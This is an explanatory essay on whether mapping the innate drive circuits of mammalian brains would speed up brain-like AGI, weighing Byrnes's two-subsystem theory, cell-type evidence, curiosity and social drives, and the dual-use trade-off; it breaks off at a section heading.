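# Could mapping the brain's innate drive circuits speed up brain-like AGI?

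## Innate drive circuits and the worry about studying them

An innate drive is a like or dislike that an animal does not have to learn, such as hunger, thirst, pain or the desire for company. In mammals, much of the circuitry behind these drives is in the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain, and in the brainstem beneath it. Neuroscientists have traced pieces of this circuitry, mostly in mice and rats, but they do not have a full wiring diagram of it for any mammal.

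Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, would like that diagram. They are planning for the possibility that engineers will someday build brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI is a machine that can do science, run companies and otherwise get things done as people can. A brain-like AGI would learn and think with algorithms similar in kind to those of the human brain, whether engineers copied them or reinvented them. It would need motives of some sort, and humans are the only known example of highly intelligent creatures whose motives make them tolerably kind.

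In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne ask the US Congress for $150 million over five years to produce connectomes, maps of the connections between individual neurons, for the brains of five small mammals. They chose the animals for their contrasting social lives: a male and a female laboratory mouse; a prairie vole, which bonds with a single mate; a territorial tree shrew; and a naked mole-rat, which lives in highly cooperative colonies. They hope that the reward circuits of these brains will give AI researchers a reference design for machines with decent motives. Both men have a stake in such work, since Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which sets up research organisations of the kind that would do the mapping, and Payne runs one of them, E11 Bio. The data would be public, and in the third year the project would release a viewer that any AI laboratory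 could query.

Any laboratory could use a map of the brain's innate drive circuits, including one with no interest in safety. If some drives make an animal clever as well as sociable, the map could help somebody build a capable brain-like agent sooner, perhaps before anyone knows how to make it humane. Funding this map, or a smaller one of just the hypothalamus and brainstem, might therefore bring AGI closer even if the aim is to make it safer.

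### Reward functions and learning algorithms

Whether that could happen depends on the distinction between a reward function and a learning algorithm. Both are parts of reinforcement learning, a way of training machines by trial and error. After an agent acts, the reward function gives the resulting situation a numerical score. The learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it gets higher scores in future.

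AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, is a clear example. Its reward function for chess is about as simple as a reward function can be. It gives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and nothing until the game ends. All the difficulty is in the learning algorithm. A neural network estimates who will win from a given position and proposes moves, and a search procedure looks ahead along the promising ones. After each game against itself, the algorithm nudges the network's adjustable numbers so that its estimates better fit the result and its proposals better fit the moves that the search favoured. After many games, the program plays better than any human.

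If the two signs are swapped, so that a loss earns +1 and a win earns −1, and training starts again from the beginning, the same learning algorithm produces an expert at forcing its opponent to win, which is a different game with its own strategy. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, gives the limiting case in which the reward of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, is fixed at zero, and it produces random outputs forever.

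Some reward functions seem harmless to study. Someone who stole only AlphaZero's would have a checkmate detector, which any competent programmer can write in an afternoon, and would be no nearer to a chess engine. But chess is an easy case because games are short and results come often, so a learner gets plenty of feedback. An animal rewarded only for leaving descendants would die before it got any. Evolution therefore added intermediate rewards, as Marblestone explains in *Asterisk*. Some are for food and warmth, and others are for play and exploration, which do little for the animal at the time but build skills it uses later. Learning how the brain computes rewards for play and exploration could be much more useful to an AI engineer than learning how to recognise checkmate, and most of the worry about drive circuits depends on how much more.

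### The two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned safety researcher, is the main source within AI safety of the idea that the brain has a reward function in a specific place that could be mapped. He divides the brain into two parts.

The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, which by his estimate make up more than nine-tenths of the human brain by volume. Like a neural network that begins from random numbers, it produces useless outputs at first and improves only as experience adjusts its connections. The steering subsystem is chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and it is mostly hard-wired. It runs the reflexes that an animal needs from birth and sends training signals, including reward, to the learning subsystem. It contains the brain's equivalent of AlphaZero's checkmate test, but with a great many entries, each of which is an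 innate drive. Marblestone points out that differences in these drives lead humans to learn social deception and squirrels to learn to bury nuts, although the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure.

Byrnes's division of the brain into two subsystems differs from the old story of a lizard brain with a rational brain on top, though people often confuse the two ideas. The earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems. He argues that the desire for justice, like hunger, traces back to small groups of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem, because a learning algorithm without reward would produce no desires. Hard-wired circuits can also change. Rats that keep winning fights become more aggressive, and researchers have found cells in the hypothalamus that change as this happens. Byrnes doesn't count this as learning, and compares it to a computer program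 that occasionally adds one to a counter.

Each subsystem also has its own processing of the senses. Signals from the eye go to the visual cortex, and separately to the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure that detects motion, faces and threats by largely innate rules. Byrnes argues that a brain of this design needs this duplication. For example, a mouse flees from a dark shape expanding overhead, which often means a bird of prey. The mouse's visual cortex may well learn to represent such shapes, but it learns its categories from experience, and nothing fixes in advance which neurons will represent which category. The genome therefore can't specify a connection from "the bird neurons" to the circuit for running away, but it can specify one from a crude innate detector in the brainstem.

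Built-in detectors can't explain every reaction, though. Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist whose work he admires. He would feel shame, and on Byrnes's theory a negative signal from the steering subsystem underlies that feeling, yet evolution can't have built a circuit that detects admired scientists. The puzzle is how a concept that a person learned at the age of twenty can trigger a reaction that was in place at birth. This is a version of the symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's name for the question of how abstract symbols get attached to things in the world.

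Byrnes's answer is a large set of predictors that he calls thought assessors. He places them in the learning subsystem, mainly in and around the striatum, and guesses that there are hundreds or thousands. Each one predicts a single signal of the steering subsystem, such as goosebumps, crying, or flight from a predator.

1. The cortex represents something, which may be a sight, a memory or a plan, as a pattern of activity across many neurons. A thought assessor receives that pattern as input.
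2. The assessor puts out a prediction, for instance that crying is likely in the next moment.
3. The steering subsystem takes in the predictions of all the assessors, combines them with information of its own about pain, hunger and the like, and produces an actual reaction, together with a reward or punishment.
4. Any gap between the prediction and the reaction adjusts the assessor. Connections from neurons that helped the prediction stay or strengthen, and connections from neurons that did not help weaken.

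After many rounds, thinking of kittens shivering in the rain is enough to bring on tears. The steering subsystem responds to a strong "crying ahead" signal, although it contains nothing about kittens. One assessor predicts how good or bad the current thought is overall. Thoughts that score well persist and can turn into actions, and other thoughts replace those that score badly.

Marblestone gives laughter as a longer example. Byrnes proposes that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when signs of mild danger coincide with good evidence of safety, as when a parent tickles a baby. Experimenters have found circuits of this kind in tickled rats. A laughter assessor would then learn which situations come before laughter. As the child learns more about the world, those situations become more abstract, until an adult laughs at a joke or out of nerves in a meeting.

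The rough outline of Byrnes's theory has some support from other animals. Fruit flies have about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron, a cell type that often carries training signals. These feed different compartments of the fly's main learning centre, which looks like a small collection of separately trained assessors. Young songbirds learn by imitating a tutor, and some of their dopamine neurons respond to whether a note has come out closer to the remembered song or further from it. The bird's brain generates this reward by comparing the note with its own memory, without any outside treat, and it suppresses these error signals when the bird sings to a mate. Neither case shows that human brains have thought assessors where Byrnes places them. Marblestone, an admirer, calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

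### Evidence from cell types

Counting the types of neuron provides a different line of evidence. Biologists can now sort brain cells by which genes each one is using, and in 2023 several teams used this method to publish atlases of the entire mouse brain, with thousands of distinct cell types. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Chen and Macosko (2026) point out that the greatest diversity of types is deep in the brain, in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum, even though the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons. Neighbouring patches of cortex share most of their types, with modest local variations, while neighbouring parts of the hypothalamus mostly have types of their own.

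Chen and Macosko express this as a power law. If N is the number of neurons in a region and T the number of types, then

T = c · N^a

where c is a constant and the exponent a measures how fast variety grows with size. In the regions that they assign to the learning subsystem, a is below 1, so that types increase more slowly than neurons. In the steering regions it is above 1, and types increase faster than neurons do. Some invented exponents give a feel for the difference. With a = 0.5, a region with a hundred times the neurons has ten times the types; with a = 1.5 it has a thousand times the types.

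Chen and Macosko borrow Byrnes's division for their explanation. General-purpose learning hardware does not need special parts for faces or music, so evolution can enlarge it by making more copies of the same unit. They think this is how the cortex of the human line could double in size relative to the chimpanzee cortex in only six million years. Evolution has to add innate behaviours one at a time, however. Swallowing, for example, takes a brainstem circuit that fires dozens of head muscles in sequence while tracking breathing, so that food stays out of the airway. There are hundreds of such routines. Chen and Macosko extend the same reasoning to drives. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of steering cells can bring on thirst, itch, nausea or something like loneliness, and human patients with electrodes in the midbrain or hypothalamus have reported despair and shame.

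This is roughly the pattern one would expect if Byrnes is right about the brain, but it supports his view less than it may seem to. A small number of part types does not show that a circuit starts out untrained, since identical transistors can make up a memory chip or a pocket calculator. Someone who believes that the cortex has innate modules could accept every count in the atlases and attribute the innate structure to the wiring. The thalamus also fits awkwardly, because it is among the diverse regions in the atlases, whereas Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, lists it with the parts that run large-scale learning algorithms. The preprint's cell counts are new evidence, but the interpretation of them is Byrnes's, so the preprint is not an independent check on his view. Chen and Macosko thank him in their acknowledgments for the idea of the two subsystems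 and for help during the writing.

### What neuroscientists dispute

Many researchers reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. In Byrnes's summary, which he describes as a caricature, the opponents include evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution built specialised modules into the mind, and Joshua Tenenbaum's school of computational cognitive science. Others think of evolution as a kind of pretraining, so the cortex would begin life partly trained, with some useful abilities. He counts as allies the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, the brain-inspired AI researchers Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, and many of the people who build computer models of the cortex. Because Byrnes takes a side in the dispute, his list is best read as a guide to who disagrees with whom.

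Not everyone likes the description of the brain as a reinforcement learner, either. In textbooks, a reinforcement learner maximises a discounted sum of future rewards,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

with γ a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less, and the rewards depend on the state of the environment and the agent's actions. Some neuroscientists object that brains do not maximise any such sum, and that talk of reward suggests a prize out in the world when the relevant signals arise inside the head. Byrnes grants most of this. He means reinforcement in the older sense from psychology, in which a child who touches a hot stove will be slower to touch it again, and he adds that reward in the brain depends partly on what the animal is thinking. For the question of mapping, the looser sense is enough. If some identifiable circuits determine what an animal finds good or bad, there is something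 to map, whatever the right mathematics for the rest turns out to be.

A larger doubt is whether AGI will be brain-like at all. Many AI researchers expect it to come from large language models, the text-trained networks behind today's chatbots, or from their descendants. If it does, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety, as Marblestone concedes. It would also be of little use to anyone trying to build AGI quickly.

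### Why safety researchers want the circuits

The case for mapping starts from the fact that the builders of a brain-like AGI could put anything in its reward function, just as a chess program can be trained to lose. Byrnes expects the wrong code to produce an agent that is callously indifferent to human welfare, however clever it is, and he says nobody yet knows what the right code would be. He takes high-functioning sociopaths as evidence that intelligence does not bring kindness with it. But most people have some compassion and some wish to follow norms, and if these come from the steering subsystem, then a working reward function for them exists and can be studied. Researchers have already found cell groups in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate parenting, sociability and aggression. Supporters of mapping want to learn how a simple hard-wired circuit makes an agent care about something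 as abstract as another person's welfare, and then design something better. None of them proposes copying all the human drives, since that would bring in spite and status-seeking too. Marblestone cautions that even a perfect understanding of how human brains come to care about others might not carry over to an artificial superintelligence.

Byrnes describes a race between two reverse-engineering projects, one on the cortex and its learning algorithms and the other on the hypothalamus and brainstem. If the cortex is understood first, he argues, people will have algorithms capable of AGI and no idea how to make the result compassionate. He wants the drive circuits reverse-engineered first, ideally very long before the cortex, and complains that nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms are working on the cortex and the regions that work with it.

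### The worry, stated as an argument

Knowledge is dual-use when it serves a protective purpose and also a harmful or risky one. In the familiar cases, someone intends the harm, as when a weapon maker uses research on how a virus spreads that could also help a vaccine maker. Knowledge of drive circuits could be risky even if nobody intended harm. A well-meaning company could use a curiosity circuit from a public database to make a better agent, and so shorten the time left to work out how to make such agents safe.

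Such cases are usually considered in terms of differential technology development. Nielsen (2024), who traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes it as the idea that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up those that enhance safety. For a single project, this means comparing how much it speeds up safety work with how much it speeds up AGI. If a map let engineers work out humane reward functions five years earlier and brought AGI forward by one year, that safety work would gain four years relative to AGI; with the numbers reversed, it would lose four. But safety work unrelated to brains also loses a year whenever AGI comes a year sooner, and this calculation omits that loss. Byrnes has made this kind of comparison for connectomics and favours it, though he allows that the most one can hope for from such forecasts is to do better than chance.

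The worry about drive circuits can be reconstructed as an argument with five premises. Its parts come from separate published claims, several of them by people who want the mapping to go ahead, so the whole argument should not be attributed to any one source.

1. A capable brain-like agent needs particular innate drives, or gains a great deal from having them.
2. Engineers cannot already supply those drives.
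3. A map of the circuits would reveal them in a form that engineers could use.
4. Having them would bring AGI forward.
5. The harm done by AGI arriving earlier would exceed the gain in safety from the map.

Advocates of mapping supply much of the support for the opening premise. Byrnes thinks that an AGI will probably need something like a curiosity drive early in its training, and Marblestone regards training signals as the ingredient that AI research has most neglected. Anyone who believes either of them has a reason to worry about the mapping they propose. But even if an AGI needs such a drive, its developers may not need neuroscientists to find it. Machine-learning researchers already write curiosity bonuses, which are extra rewards for reaching situations that are new or that teach the agent something. If these are good enough, a map of the biological version would add little.

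The premise about usable form creates difficulties for both sides, because a wiring diagram is a long way from a rule that somebody can program. Byrnes says that connectomic data would still need a lot of interpretation and probably further experiments. Chen and Macosko expect that researchers will have to work through the steering subsystem's cell types exhaustively, without counting on shared principles. The difficulty of reading the map doesn't settle the dual-use worry, since a map too obscure to help researchers reproduce curiosity is unlikely to help them reproduce compassion. The two drives may also not be equally hard to read. A drive towards novelty might need only a signal that something surprising has happened, whereas compassion has to respond somehow to what another creature feels. If so, the part of the map that helps capability could be usable years before the part that helps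 safety.

Even if engineers get the drives, AGI comes sooner only if the drives were holding it up. As a first approximation, brain-like AGI has to wait for whichever arrives last, the learning algorithm or the drives. If the learning algorithm is twenty years off and adequate drives are five years off, getting the drives in two years saves no time. If it is the other way round, each year saved on the drives brings AGI a year closer. This is only an approximation, because a good set of drives might also make it easier to test candidate learning algorithms. An objector therefore has to show that lacking the drives would delay AGI. The objector must also defend the last premise, which weighs the size of the speedup against the benefits of mapping. Someone could accept that mapping will hasten AGI by a few months and still think it well worth doing.

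An objector could also reach the same conclusion without the first three premises, because mapping might expose the brain's learning algorithm along with its drives. The Marblestone and Payne proposal would map whole brains, including the cortex, and its microscopes and software would work on any tissue. Byrnes thinks the learning algorithm should come last. If the data revealed it, it would hardly matter whether curiosity circuits are useful or whether engineers can already imitate them. The objector would then have to show only that the lack of the learning algorithm was holding back AGI, and that the map's contribution to safety did not make up for the lost time.

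## Which innate drives a general intelligence needs

If a brain-like AGI could become intelligent with almost any reward function, copying the brain's would help little. The worry that mapping could speed up AGI therefore starts from the claim that an agent needs certain innate drives. Byrnes gives the fullest account of what they might be. His *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, revised in January 2026, sorts everything that a steering subsystem could contain into three categories.

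| Category | Byrnes's examples | Do capable humans have it? | Will future AGIs have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Whatever the steering subsystem must do for general intelligence to develop | Possibly a curiosity drive; possibly a drive to attend to people, language or technology; possibly signals that help set up the learning subsystem | Yes, by definition | Yes |
| B. Everything else in a typical human's steering subsystem | Social instincts, which underlie love, guilt, loyalty and the sense of justice; the drives behind disgust, awe, hunger, pain and fear of spiders | Often, but not always | Only if researchers find out exactly how these drives work and persuade developers to include them |
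| C. Every other possibility, mostly unlike anything in an animal | A drive to increase a company's bank balance, to invent a better solar cell, or to do what a supervisor wants (which nobody knows how to program) | No | Yes, unless someone talks the developers out of it |

The table lists drives rather than the goals people would mention if asked. Wanting to get out of debt is a goal, and it depends on learned concepts. The drives are whatever makes being in debt feel bad.

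Byrnes expects developers to take the shortest route to AGI by combining a reverse-engineered learning subsystem with the drives in Category A and some convenient reward from Category C, and to think about kindness only once the system works. Safety researchers mostly want to understand Category B. If Byrnes has drawn the line between A and B in the right place, a project could study compassion without studying curiosity, and little of what it published would help anyone build a more capable agent. The separation fails if an agent lacking certain social instincts would never become generally intelligent, or would take much longer to get there.

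Byrnes's vaguest candidate for Category A is the set of signals that help set up the learning subsystem. In his account, only some parts of that subsystem get the main reward signal, and others get their own error signals or settings that control how they learn. An AGI would need some arrangement of this kind, though perhaps not the human one. Byrnes gives no further detail and calls his own paragraph on the subject unhelpfully vague. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Marblestone gives his hunch that evolution built many specific training signals for different brain areas and turns them on at different stages of development. If he is right, Category A could be a long list that engineers would struggle to reinvent, but nobody has produced that list.

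### Curiosity early in training

Byrnes is more definite about curiosity. He assumes an AGI won't work without a curiosity drive, and he thinks it will need the drive mainly at the start.

An AGI that already knows a great deal about the world doesn't have to enjoy finding things out. If it is trying to invent a better solar cell, it will look for new information and run experiments with surprising results because it has learned that this helps. Developers could probably switch off its innate curiosity drive without much loss. But an agent at the beginning of its training doesn't know that solar cells exist, or that information is useful for anything. Something has to reward it for exploring before exploring has led to anything useful. Byrnes calls this a bootstrapping issue and thinks the reward has to come from the steering subsystem.

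The argument is convincing for an agent that starts from scratch in a world where useful results are rare. It doesn't apply to every learner. AlphaZero, for example, needed no curiosity reward because it got plenty of feedback from short games against an opponent of its own strength. Inventing solar cells offers no comparable source of feedback. Byrnes also points to machine learning, where curiosity bonuses helped agents with a video game they had long failed at.

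If curiosity matters only early on, engineers may need just a crude version of the drive, one that works until the agent can see for itself that information is worth having.

It is also unclear how much of the curiosity drive a map of the hypothalamus and brainstem would show. A reader of Byrnes's post asked whether curiosity might come from the organisation of the cortex, as a motive to reduce prediction errors. Byrnes replied that people do not behave as if that were their only motive, since they seek novelty and hardly anyone chooses to spend all day in a dark room, where there would be little to predict wrongly. He agreed that signals from the cortex and nearby regions feed into the calculation of reward. In the cases he had seen, he thought it made more sense to count the connecting circuitry as part of the brainstem and hypothalamus, but he admitted that the boundary is a bit arbitrary.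 Researchers who mapped only the brainstem and hypothalamus might find where the signal arrives without learning what it represents.

Another problem is that curiosity could draw an agent to any subject. Byrnes's example is Rule 110, which repeatedly recolours a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours, yet the resulting patterns can be complex enough to carry out any computation. An agent that simply liked finding patterns might run Rule 110 in its head forever and ignore the physical universe. Or it might study the shapes of clouds and never take an interest in people or machines.

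He therefore suspects that an AGI would also need a drive to attend to certain things, such as human activity, language or technology. He isn't sure, and he thinks this drive too might matter only early in training. Developers could partly direct the agent's attention by controlling what it sees, since an agent in a virtual library has no clouds to look at. But they can't so easily stop it from playing with patterns in its head.

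### Attention to faces and voices

Humans seem to be born with a drive of this sort. For faces, Byrnes cites *CONSPEC and CONLERN* (1991), in which Morton and Johnson describe an experiment they ran with colleagues on 24 newborns, who were on average 37 minutes old. Each baby lay on an experimenter's lap under a large protractor while she moved a white, head-shaped card slowly to one side. One card showed a simple drawing of a face, another the same features scrambled, and the third was blank. The experimenter could see only the backs of the cards and didn't know which one she was holding. On average, the babies' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees, the scrambled face through 40 and the blank through 21.

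The difference between the face and the scrambled face is much smaller than the difference between either of them and the blank. Much of the attraction seems to come from the presence of any pattern, and in later work the same researchers found that a checkerboard suited to newborn eyesight drew far more attention than the face. The arrangement of the features also matters. Morton and Johnson cite an experiment by Kleiner on 48 babies whose average age was less than two days. She showed them a face alongside a lattice-like picture with the same mixture of coarse and fine detail, and they spent 69% of the time looking at the face.

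Tests on older babies at first seemed contradictory. At five weeks, babies in a slowly rotating chair turned their heads further to keep a face in view than they did for other patterns, but they looked no longer at a still face than at a scrambled one. At ten weeks it was the other way round. Morton and Johnson concluded that babies have two mechanisms. One is present at birth and makes them turn towards anything roughly like a face, perhaps even just three dark blobs in the right places. It seems to fade between four and six weeks. The other learns what faces look like and begins to guide babies' gaze at about two months. This is close to Byrnes's division between steering and learning, and it fits his guess that an attention drive might be needed only early.

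The idea came from experiments on imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick becomes attached to the first conspicuous thing it sees. *The two-process theory of face processing* (Johnson, Senju and Tomalski, 2014) reviews these experiments. In a laboratory, chicks become attached to almost any moving object larger than a matchbox, including a rotating red box, but in the wild they become attached to their mother. Chicks raised in the dark prefer anything with the head and neck of a bird, whatever the species. This preference is enough to direct them to the hen, who is usually the only such object nearby. Damage to the part of the forebrain that learns the attachment impairs the learned preference but not the original bias. Johnson and colleagues think that the human bias likewise selects what the young cortex sees, and so guides what it learns.

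A very crude detector can evidently have a large effect on what a powerful learner learns. But the chick that imprinted on a red box also learned perfectly well, though it learned the wrong thing for a chicken. So the imprinting experiments support the idea that attention drives decide what an animal learns about, but they give little reason to think that an animal couldn't learn without them.

Psychologists still dispute whether the bias towards faces is innate. Some think faces merely happen to suit newborns' weak eyesight. Charles Nelson has argued that babies see more faces than other objects, and that this experience shapes the brain from the first minutes. Morton and Johnson give two reasons to doubt such rapid learning. The staff in an earlier study, which tested babies at about nine minutes old, wore partial face masks, and the preference in Morton and Johnson's own experiments did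 not grow with age over the first hours.

The evidence on speech is weaker. Byrnes cites *An attentional-bias account of language emergence* (2026), in which Reynolds argues that evolution gave humans a bias in what they notice, but no special machinery for grammar. On this theory, an infant treats speech addressed to it, with eye contact and a rhythmic tone, as especially reliable evidence about the world. The argument is theoretical, though Reynolds proposes three tests that could show it to be false, including a study of newborns' preferences. Reynolds also cites Byrnes's work, so the two are not entirely independent.

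Newborns prefer voices to other sounds, but they like the calls of rhesus monkeys as much as human voices, and they don't single out human speech until about three months. This early preference could come from another crude detector, but it could also be partly learned, because a foetus can hear. Silvestri, Polver and colleagues (2025) found in *Newborns’ attention to socio-emotional prosodic cues from voices* that experience of speech and music in the womb shapes how newborns process voices. Dolan (2026) reports in *Newborn brains respond more strongly to crying than to speech, study finds* that researchers found a stronger response in newborns' brains to other infants' cries than to spoken sentences. According to CEA's *Statistical learning beyond words in human neonates* (2025), Ghislaine Dehaene's team in France recorded newborns' brain activity and concluded that newborns' ability to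 pick up statistical patterns in speech is general and covers speakers' voices as well as syllables. This is consistent with Reynolds's view, since a general learner with a bias towards speech might not need a special module for language.

Even if the biases towards faces and speech are both innate, neither is necessary for intelligence. Children born blind never see a face, and children born deaf never hear speech, yet they can grow up as intelligent as anyone else. At most, a human learner may need something to draw them towards other people, through whichever senses they have.

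### Whether social instincts are necessary

Byrnes thinks a general intelligence doesn't need the rest of our social drives, such as sympathy, guilt, jealousy and the sense of fairness. His main evidence is high-functioning sociopaths, people with psychopathy who manage well in ordinary life. He has known a couple who understood language, mathematics and other people, and carried out elaborate plans. He says that anyone would call an AI that could do as much an AGI. They could also answer questions about what is honourable or just, but had no wish to act accordingly. He also cites people with autism, people with schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and more or less lacks negative social emotions. All of these people have general intelligence, though their social drives differ greatly. He guesses that people with typical social instincts are slightly underrepresented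 among the most brilliant scientists, and he doubts that these instincts help intelligence.

These cases show that general intelligence doesn't require the usual human mixture of social drives. They are much weaker evidence that an agent could be generally intelligent without any social drives, because none of these people clearly lacks them all.

Byrnes says in a footnote that the underlying circuits are probably built in much the same way in everybody, but that the strength of each drive varies, and some may be so weak that they are effectively absent. He grants that sociopaths have some social instincts, since they are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. But he thinks an AGI may need that same interest in people to keep it from spending its life on clouds. In a later discussion, he suggests that sociopaths care little for approval, while a separate drive for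 dominance may be strong in some of them.

The other cases have problems too. In a separate exchange with a reader, Byrnes speculates that some people become autistic because another person's attention affects them so strongly that they learn to avoid it. If so, their social drives are working and may even be too strong. Schizophrenia usually appears in late adolescence or adulthood, after a person has done most of the learning that made them intelligent. SM lacks an amygdala, but Byrnes places the amygdala in the brain's learning subsystem, so her hypothalamus and brainstem may still contain all the usual drives. If he is right about the anatomy, she has lost some of the machinery that connects those drives to what she knows.

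All these people also grew up among others with ordinary social drives, who talked to them, corrected them, and wrote the textbooks. A sociopath can learn calculus partly because somebody else wanted to teach it. The cases therefore can't show what would happen in a world where nobody had such drives. This objection matters less for AGI, which would also learn from humans, or at least from their books. A more serious problem is that a person with weak social drives is still very different from an agent with none, and Byrnes has no example of such an agent.

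His choice of high-functioning sociopaths also limits what he can conclude. One brilliant sociopath is enough to refute the claim that intelligence requires a conscience. But finding out whether weak social drives usually hold people back would require studying less successful sociopaths too, including those who dropped out of school. His remark about scientists is a guess, as he acknowledges.

### Learning from other people

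The best reason for moving some social instincts into Category A comes from research on cultural learning. Nobody works out arithmetic, farming and the causes of disease alone in one lifetime, and even a first language takes a child many thousands of hours of exposure over several years. Human intelligence as we know it depends on learning from others, so it also depends on whatever makes a child watch people, copy them and care about getting things right.

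Innate drives could help a child learn from other people. A child who finds people interesting will see more of what they do, one who likes to imitate will practise it, and one who wants the approval of skilled people will notice when they frown. In the interview with Patel, Marblestone says that people have to connect innate social responses to what they have learned about the world to seek status, learn from knowledgeable people, and exchange skills with friends but not enemies.

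*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* (Cadenas, 2023) similarly argues that approval and disapproval act as reward and punishment, and that this helped norms spread from person to person from early in human history. Cadenas is surprised that the best-known theorists of cultural evolution, including Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, have said so little about reinforcement. The paper offers an argument about norms and no experiment, so it doesn't show that a child who didn't care about approval would be slow to learn arithmetic.

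Byrnes proposes an innate drive, which he calls approval reward, that makes it feel good to be liked and admired. He agrees that it is useful to humans, because it wins them allies and leads them to follow norms, many of which probably exist for good reasons that are not obvious. When a reader asked why evolution had favoured this drive over sociopathy, he answered that an ideal planner wouldn't need it, because such a planner would seek approval only when that was useful. Humans, especially young ones, plan too badly for that, so evolution made approval pleasant in itself. He draws a comparison with people who cannot feel pain, who are often careless about injuries even though they know they will regret them. He doesn't expect AGIs to plan this badly.

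That answer is hard to reconcile with his bootstrapping argument, because an AGI at the start of its training is not an ideal planner either. It doesn't know that surprises are worth looking for, or that some people know more than others and would teach it better if it pleased them. If this early ignorance is a reason to give it curiosity, it seems to be a reason to give it some liking for approval as well. Byrnes could reply that curiosity alone would lead it to understand what teachers are for. That may be true, but it needs evidence, and the clinical cases don't provide it, since even people who care little for approval may have had other social drives to get them started.

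The cultural-learning argument also has a weak point, because it assumes that the drives are innate. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes rejects the prevailing view that humans inherit mechanisms, including motives, specialised for dealing with norms. She proposes a larger role for cultural evolution. If she is right, some apparent drives are learned, and a map of the steering subsystem would not contain them. A general liking for approval could still be innate, however, since it needn't be specialised for norms.

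If the argument holds even in part, safety research and capability research overlap. A wish for approval helps make people behave decently, so safety researchers have good reason to study it, but it may also help make people teachable. Sympathy looks easier to separate from capability, because being upset by another creature's pain seems unlikely to help anyone learn a subject like chemistry.

Still, an AGI might not have to learn as a child does. Language models have absorbed a great deal of human knowledge by predicting the next word of a text, without a drive to seek a teacher's approval. They also need no drive to pay attention to the text, because developers choose it for them. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested putting a trained model at the centre of the learning subsystem, which might remove the need to reward curiosity, but wondered whether the result would still count as brain-like.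 Developers could also reward a more brain-like learner directly for predicting text. No animal has that drive, but it might serve much of the same purpose as approval-seeking in a child.

This reply seems to defeat the claim that an AGI must have human social drives to acquire human knowledge. It works less well for skills that people teach by demonstration and never write down. It also doesn't rule out that an agent with such drives would learn from people faster, which would be enough to make the drives relevant to capability.

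### How easy the necessary drives might be to build

Byrnes thinks the necessary part of a steering subsystem is small. He notes that the telencephalon, which contains the cortex and most of the other regions he thinks learn from scratch, makes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. He takes this to mean that flexible intelligence requires a very large learning subsystem. The figures suggest that growth in the learning parts accounts for much of the difference between a frog and a person, but they can't show that the rest is simple, since a small component can be hard to design.

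He says he doesn't really know what is in Category A. If his guess is roughly right, he thinks it wouldn't be too hard to build, and would be far easier than reverse-engineering the whole hypothalamus and brainstem. Machine-learning researchers and psychologists have already published a good deal on curiosity. A drive to attend to language would need only a program that can tell, with reasonable accuracy, whether a sound is human speech, which he considers trivial with today's tools. He doesn't estimate how hard it would be to build the signals that help set up the learning subsystem, and these could turn out to be the hard part.

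All this concerns a steering subsystem good enough for a capable agent. Byrnes thinks a safe one is a much harder problem. He says a competent researcher might get the capable version working after a couple of tries, without years of research, or it might be "super hard". He thinks it is very difficult to predict how long this would take, and that people should remain uncertain.

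## Whether humans learn fast because of their reward functions

An agent that could manage with a few crude drives might still learn much faster with better ones. If so, AI developers would want a map of the brain's drive circuits even if they could build brain-like AGI without it. Learning faster here means being more sample-efficient, or needing less data or experience to reach a given level of skill. A program that masters a game in ten matches is more sample-efficient than one that needs ten thousand, even if it does more computing between matches.

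By this measure people are far ahead of AI. Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million by adulthood. Developers train the leading language models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), which is at least fifty thousand times as much. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because they know far more about law, medicine and foreign languages than most people, and they can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing a single example. But Patel points out that even a model that already knows a great deal needs hundreds of human experts to write examples and marking schemes for each new skill. In reinforcement learning, the model may attempt the same task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student would do a textbook problem once or twice.

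One possible explanation is that brains are bigger. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and Patel puts the leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that play a similar part. Larger models do need less data. A formula from the Chinchilla study, by researchers at DeepMind, gives an idea of how much less:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

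L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. The rest are constants that the researchers estimated from experiments. In a model that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation, the two fractions are about the same size. If N becomes infinite, the first fraction vanishes, and the second can almost double without increasing the error. Since β is about 0.28, that lets D shrink by a factor of eight or nine. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that size can't explain a gap of a factor of thousands or more. The formula describes one kind of network learning to predict text, and it may not apply to brains. But if he is right, the explanation must lie in what people know at birth, how they learn, or what they find rewarding.

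### Marblestone's case for training signals

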